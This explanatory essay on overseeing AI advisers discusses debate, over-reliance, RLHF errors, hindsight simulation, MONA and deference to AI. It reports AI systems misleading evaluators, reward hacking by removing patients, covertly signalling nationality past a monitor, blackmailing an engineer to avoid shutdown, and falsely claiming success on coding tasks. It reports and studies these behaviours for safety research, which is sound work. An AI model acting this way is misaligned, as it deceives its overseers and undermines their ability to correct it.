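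Tipping points cause a separate difficulty. With a regrowth rate of 0.3 and a catch of 520 tonnes, a cod stock above about 2,230 tonnes recovers and a smaller one collapses. If surveys put the stock at 2,200 tonnes, give or take 200, nobody knows which will happen. The protocol guarantees that an honest prover can win, but only if the prover can tell whether every smaller claim is true, and here it can't. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward an AI that says it doesn't know and can justify that answer. Such an answer might be the most useful result of a debate about a fishery this close to collapse.

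### Help that makes people rely on AI too much

A simpler approach than debate is to let AI make the judgements it is sure about and give people the rest. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tried this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. An AI fact-checker that searched the web correctly classified 87.7% of them as accurate or inaccurate. Individual people got 75.1% right, and majority votes among them got 80.6%.

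But people did better than the AI on the sentences it was least sure about. On the 280 where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Using the human votes for those sentences and the AI's answers for the others raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When people also saw the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected, but not its reasoning or conclusions, accuracy reached 91.3%.

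Showing people more of the AI's work made them rely on it too much. People who saw its evidence, reasoning and conclusions were right 86% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 71% for people without help. But when the AI was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help, even though the researchers had warned them it could be wrong. Search results and quotations on their own were the only kind of help that improved accuracy when the AI was right without reducing it when the AI was wrong.

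Jain and colleagues also tried a one-round debate, in which people saw two complete arguments for opposite conclusions. The debate didn't make people rely on the AI too much, but it didn't help them either. They may have ignored it.

These effects changed with practice. In a later round, people from the same pool were 82.7% accurate without help, up from 75.1%. The quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's full work with its confidence now reduced accuracy. An organisation that tested its AI assistance only once could end up making its experts less accurate.

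The danger may be greater with complex systems, where overseers have good reason to think the AI knows more than they do. *Confirmation bias* (2025) argues that this belief makes people more likely to defer when they shouldn't. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that people given a persuasive explanation might always defer, which could defeat the purpose of human oversight. For the cod quota, a sensible precaution would be to withhold the adviser's conclusion until the overseer has seen the catch and the measured regrowth and decided which is larger.

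Dividing the work between people and AI would be harder. Jain and colleagues had reliable answers for all 1,918 sentences, so they could see when the AI's confidence was justified and when people did better, and they used this to choose the 62% threshold. A fisheries ministry would need hundreds of past quota decisions with known results to choose a threshold this way.

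## Training an AI adviser when its evaluators judge badly

An overseer who misjudges a cod quota harms one fishery, but an adviser trained on thousands of such misjudgements learns to repeat the mistake wherever people use it.

Suppose the clinic from the first example is choosing between two plans. It has 1,000 people waiting, and each week it receives 120 referrals and treats 100 patients. Plan A sends family doctors new guidelines, which cut referrals to 110 a week. Plan B keeps referrals at 120 and pays a neighbouring hospital to treat another 25 patients a week. After a year, the waiting list would grow to 1,520 under Plan A and shrink to 740 under Plan B. But raters who use the correlation heuristic expect the list to rise and fall with referrals, so they prefer Plan A.

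To fit the reward model in RLHF, developers commonly use the formula

$$P(\text{rater prefers A}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores that the reward model gives the two plans. If a share $w$ of raters prefer Plan A, the gap between the scores is $\ln\frac{w}{1-w}$. Training for high scores usually includes a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the adviser's original behaviour. If this training works perfectly, then

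$$\text{new odds of recommending A} = \text{old odds} \times \left(\frac{w}{1-w}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The table assumes that the adviser recommended Plan A 20% of the time before training.

| Raters who prefer Plan A | Adviser recommends A, strong penalty ($\beta$ = 0.25) | Adviser recommends A, weak penalty ($\beta$ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5% | 0.4% |
| 55% | 36% | 65% |
| 70% | 88% | 99.9% |

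When 70% of the raters are wrong, training makes the adviser wrong more than 70% of the time. Adding raters wouldn't help, but letting them read a debate before rating might. This can happen even if the adviser understands waiting lists. It mostly recommended Plan B before training, and it might still calculate both lists correctly if asked.

### Do trained models become more convincing when they are wrong?

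Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on approval makes wrong answers harder to catch. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program.

| Task | Wrong answers accepted, before → after training | All judgements that were mistaken, before → after |
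|---|---|---|
| Reading, rewarded by a model of how people judged similar answers | 41% → 65% | 43% → 59% |
| Reading, rewarded by a model of general user preferences | 47% → 70% | 41% → 48% |
| Programming | 30% → 48% | 31% → 46% |

Evaluators' approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, but the answers were barely more correct. The evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so they weren't being lazy. On the reading task, the trained model invented evidence that was more believable and contradicted itself less. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

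Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems with the experiment, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The training software had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the reading examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the passages. In their rerun, the model learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time.

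When they supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model and made a few other changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while becoming less accurate. They reran only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human evaluations. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information by design, because real evaluators don't have full information either.

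This greatly weakens the evidence that ordinary training makes models misleading. It also suggests that a reward that depends on the facts protects against the problem. For a reading test, the developer can supply the rest of the passage. For a two-year plan, the missing facts are about the future, so raters are more like the reward model that never saw the story. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

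*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar result. After training, more than 80% of a model's responses received a perfect rating, but on a shopping test the model made more unverified claims and more statements that were true but misleading.

### Waiting for the outcome

A developer could ignore the evaluators' approval and reward the adviser for the results of its advice. This worked well in the beer game because a computer could play a whole game in moments. But a clinic's plan takes two years. If 200 clinics each tried one plan every two years, collecting 10,000 results would take a century.

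The measured outcome can also be misleading. Suppose the adviser earns a reward whenever the waiting list gets shorter. In March it recommends writing to patients to ask whether they still want an appointment, and in June it recommends removing anyone who hasn't replied. Each step seems reasonable, but together they drop patients who have moved house or can't read the letter. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this multi-step reward hacking, in which several actions combine to earn a high reward in a way the designer wouldn't want.

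Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol, is an example of a plan that nobody understands. Experts first took it for a blunder and later called it brilliant. The rules of Go determine who won, so a strange move that wins is a good move. A strange hospital plan that scores well might also be brilliant, or it might exploit a flaw in how the hospital counts its patients.

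### Showing raters a simulated future

*Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation* (RLHS) still uses raters, but before they score the AI's advice, it shows them what a simulator predicts would happen if the user followed it. For the clinic, raters would see lists of 1,520 and 740 instead of having to imagine them.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that ordinary raters score their own prediction of the outcome, which the AI can influence by sounding optimistic. A separate simulator removes the incentive to sound optimistic, as long as it doesn't see what the AI said. The simulator can still make mistakes, but the AI can't cause them by making its advice sound better.

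The researchers tested the method mainly on shopping assistants, using another AI to play the raters during training. The assistant knew each product's features, but the customer didn't. With ordinary training, one assistant learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when none of them did. The researchers then had 200 people use assistants trained in each way, and scored each choice at −1 if the product didn't meet the customer's requirement, 0 if the customer bought nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

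| | Ordinary training | Hindsight simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before seeing the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after seeing the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual value of the choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row is the most worrying for an overseer. People were about equally satisfied with both assistants until they learned what they had bought, so a satisfaction survey at the end of the conversation would not have revealed a problem.

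A television either has 8K resolution or it doesn't, so this was easy to simulate. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long, multi-stage processes will need a more elaborate simulator. If the clinic hires staff, a simulator without the referral loop would show raters a list of 480 after two years, when it would really be 870. If another plan would bring the list down to 600, raters would still prefer hiring, and the adviser would learn to recommend the worse plan. Hindsight simulation therefore replaces the raters' errors with the simulator's. That usually helps with stock-flow failure, because software adds up flows correctly, but not with a missing cause.

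### Rewarding only plans that people understand

MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, deals with the patient-letters problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action to maximise

$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward now, the other terms are later rewards, and $\gamma$ determines how much those count. MONA replaces everything after the first term with the overseer's opinion:

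$$r_t + A_t$$

$A_t$ is how much the overseer expects the action to help in future. The overseer sets this score without seeing the action's results. When the list shrinks in June, none of the reward is credited to the March letters, so training gives the adviser no reason to send them as preparation for removing patients.

In one experiment, an AI rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected them using only the rewritten version. The researchers had set up the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the AI learned to signal nationality through its tone, for example by describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one, and the monitor rarely penalised this. With MONA,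 the AI did about as well as it could without using nationality.

The researchers then replaced the overseer's opinion with a simulation. A fixed copy of the AI finished each application, the result determined the approval score, and the hidden signals came back. Farquhar and colleagues use this finding to criticise hindsight feedback, including RLHS, because it rewards a plan for its results even when nobody understands how the plan achieved them.

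But MONA doesn't address the clinic's original problem, because recommending Plan A is a single step, and a rater who thinks it will work approves of it. Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't prevent such mistakes. It could even make the adviser less useful by training it to stay within what its overseers understand. In the beer game, many overseers would have rejected the correct order of 20 cases. In a simple simulated world, MONA's basic idea still worked with noisy approval scores if the AI could look a few steps ahead. This result is encouraging for random errors, but raters who use the correlation heuristic all err in the same direction.

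The better method depends on what the adviser does. Hindsight simulation seems more useful for an adviser that recommends a single plan and then leaves. If the adviser runs the clinic from week to week and can affect its records, MONA addresses a danger that hindsight simulation might make worse. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the AI systems of 2025, because people could still detect and fix most reward hacking.

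### Training on questions with known answers

A developer could also train the adviser only on questions that people can grade reliably, such as department store problems, simulated fisheries and short-range forecasts, and hope that it gives equally honest and careful advice about everything else.

Two AI advisers could score equally well in training despite having learned different habits. One might have learned to give the answer it thinks is correct, and the other the answer it expects the evaluator to accept. These answers differ only on questions where the evaluator is wrong, which the developer has left out of training because nobody can grade them.

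Evidence is mixed on whether good behaviour carries over to other tasks. Liang and colleagues trained shopping assistants with hindsight simulation, which also made them somewhat more truthful on unrelated tests, while ordinary training made them slightly worse on most measures.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI model that sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI behaved well reduced the misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. But training on dilemmas close to the test didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate audits of other situations, so a developer who looked only at the original test would have mistakenly thought the problem was nearly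 solved.

Training on examples in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice matched the best results on the original test with about one twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did better in a broader assessment. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. The rate was 19% when the researchers skipped the final step of rewriting the answers to fit Anthropic's written principles for the model.

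This is good evidence that some training carries over to quite different situations, but it would be risky to assume that it always does. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape the character of Anthropic's models often change their behaviour only in narrow contexts.

More importantly, these studies concern conduct that anyone reading a transcript can recognise as wrong, such as blackmail. Nobody can see at a glance that a 30-year fishing plan leaves out a feedback loop, and even a perfectly honest adviser could make that mistake.

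A partial test would be to hold back from training some questions with known answers that most people get wrong, such as when the department store is emptiest. An adviser that gives the popular wrong answer may have learned to please its examiners. A correct answer is weaker evidence that it has not, because a capable model may recognise a famous puzzle.

### Errors that collect where reviewers don't look

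*Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues more generally that training on human approval removes the errors reviewers notice, so the errors that remain are mostly ones they miss. The paper is mainly about AI systems that do safety research, but its reasoning applies to any work that has no clear standard of success and is reviewed by people whose judgement is systematically flawed.

Suppose an adviser produces 1,000 plans, 100 of which contain one error each. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones.

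| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 20 | 74 | 26 |
| After training, if subtle errors stay the same | 10 | 20 | 11 | 19 |
| After training, if reviewers prefer plans with subtle errors | 10 | 40 | 13 | 37 |

In the second row, training has made the adviser better in every way. In the third, more bad plans get through than before, as would happen if reviewers shared the raters' preference for Plan A. The reviewers would find 11 errors in one case and 13 in the other, so they would probably see both as improvements.

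The paper gives other reasons to expect trouble. AI systems may make mistakes that no person would make, and reviewers may not think to look for them. Copies of a model share the same training, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Some current models also misreport their work. For example, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples on impossible coding tasks.

In most fields, people discover such errors through later experience. The clinic would eventually notice that its list was too long, and could change its plan and perhaps its adviser. Repeated correction is much less useful for a decision that a country makes once, or for judging whether an AI is safe to release.

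Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, avoided the problem by choosing faults that existing tests could measure. AI agents found training methods that reduced ten kinds of fault, including deception and flattery, and the improvements carried over to tests not used in training. The agents' methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers. Anthropic cautioned that the audits only approximate real misbehaviour, and that the researchers hadn't checked whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks. The approach is promising for faults that people can already measure, but most of the possible faults in a plan for a fishery are not of that kind.

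### Deferring to advice that nobody can check

If people judge an adviser's plans badly, overruling it can do harm. Suppose an adviser is right about 90% of yes-or-no decisions and its overseer would be right about 60%. An overseer who always insists on their own answer lowers accuracy from 90% to 60%. But nobody can measure an adviser's accuracy on advice that can't be checked.

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* goes much further than hospital plans. It considers letting AI systems do almost all the work of managing the risks from advanced AI, including building their successors and making strategic decisions. It argues that checking everything will become too slow as AI improves, and that people who insist on it will fall behind those who don't. It also describes deferring in a rush as a source of huge risks, and says that having more time would be much better.

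It also sets demanding conditions. The AI systems must not secretly work against the people who rely on them. They must pursue those people's interests even in large, open-ended tasks where nobody can check the results, and must judge well where feedback is poor or absent. They must continue to accept correction, and people must keep control of long-term decisions about values, such as how to govern the world.

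The post recommends deferring to systems only slightly more capable than the work requires, since weaker systems are easier to oversee and less likely to scheme. These systems needn't be perfect at first, because if they are good enough, each generation should make the next more trustworthy. Redwood Research calls this the "Basin of Good Deference". The post tentatively estimates that, with a good start and about a month's lead over outside dangers, such systems would have a more than 90% chance of managing the risks.

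That estimate depends heavily on the good start, which people would have to establish using the same poor judgement that made deference attractive. They would also get little feedback on whether an AI is wise about questions that lack feedback. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that researchers could gather a lot of convincing evidence and still reach the wrong conclusion, even if no AI was trying to deceive them. If the first system had a subtle flaw, it might pass the flaw on to its successors instead of correcting it. Redwood Research thinks something like the basin probably exists, but says it is unclear how easy it would be to reach.

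Checking for hidden motives may also be getting harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's. In response, Anthropic's researchers are developing ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly.

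Partial deference, which Redwood Research also discusses, makes more sense for ordinary advice. A clinic could let an adviser set the weekly operating schedule, because a bad week does limited harm and shows up quickly in the records. But a city would be unwise to rely on the adviser's success with schedules if it recommended building houses on the only suitable site for a future flood barrier.
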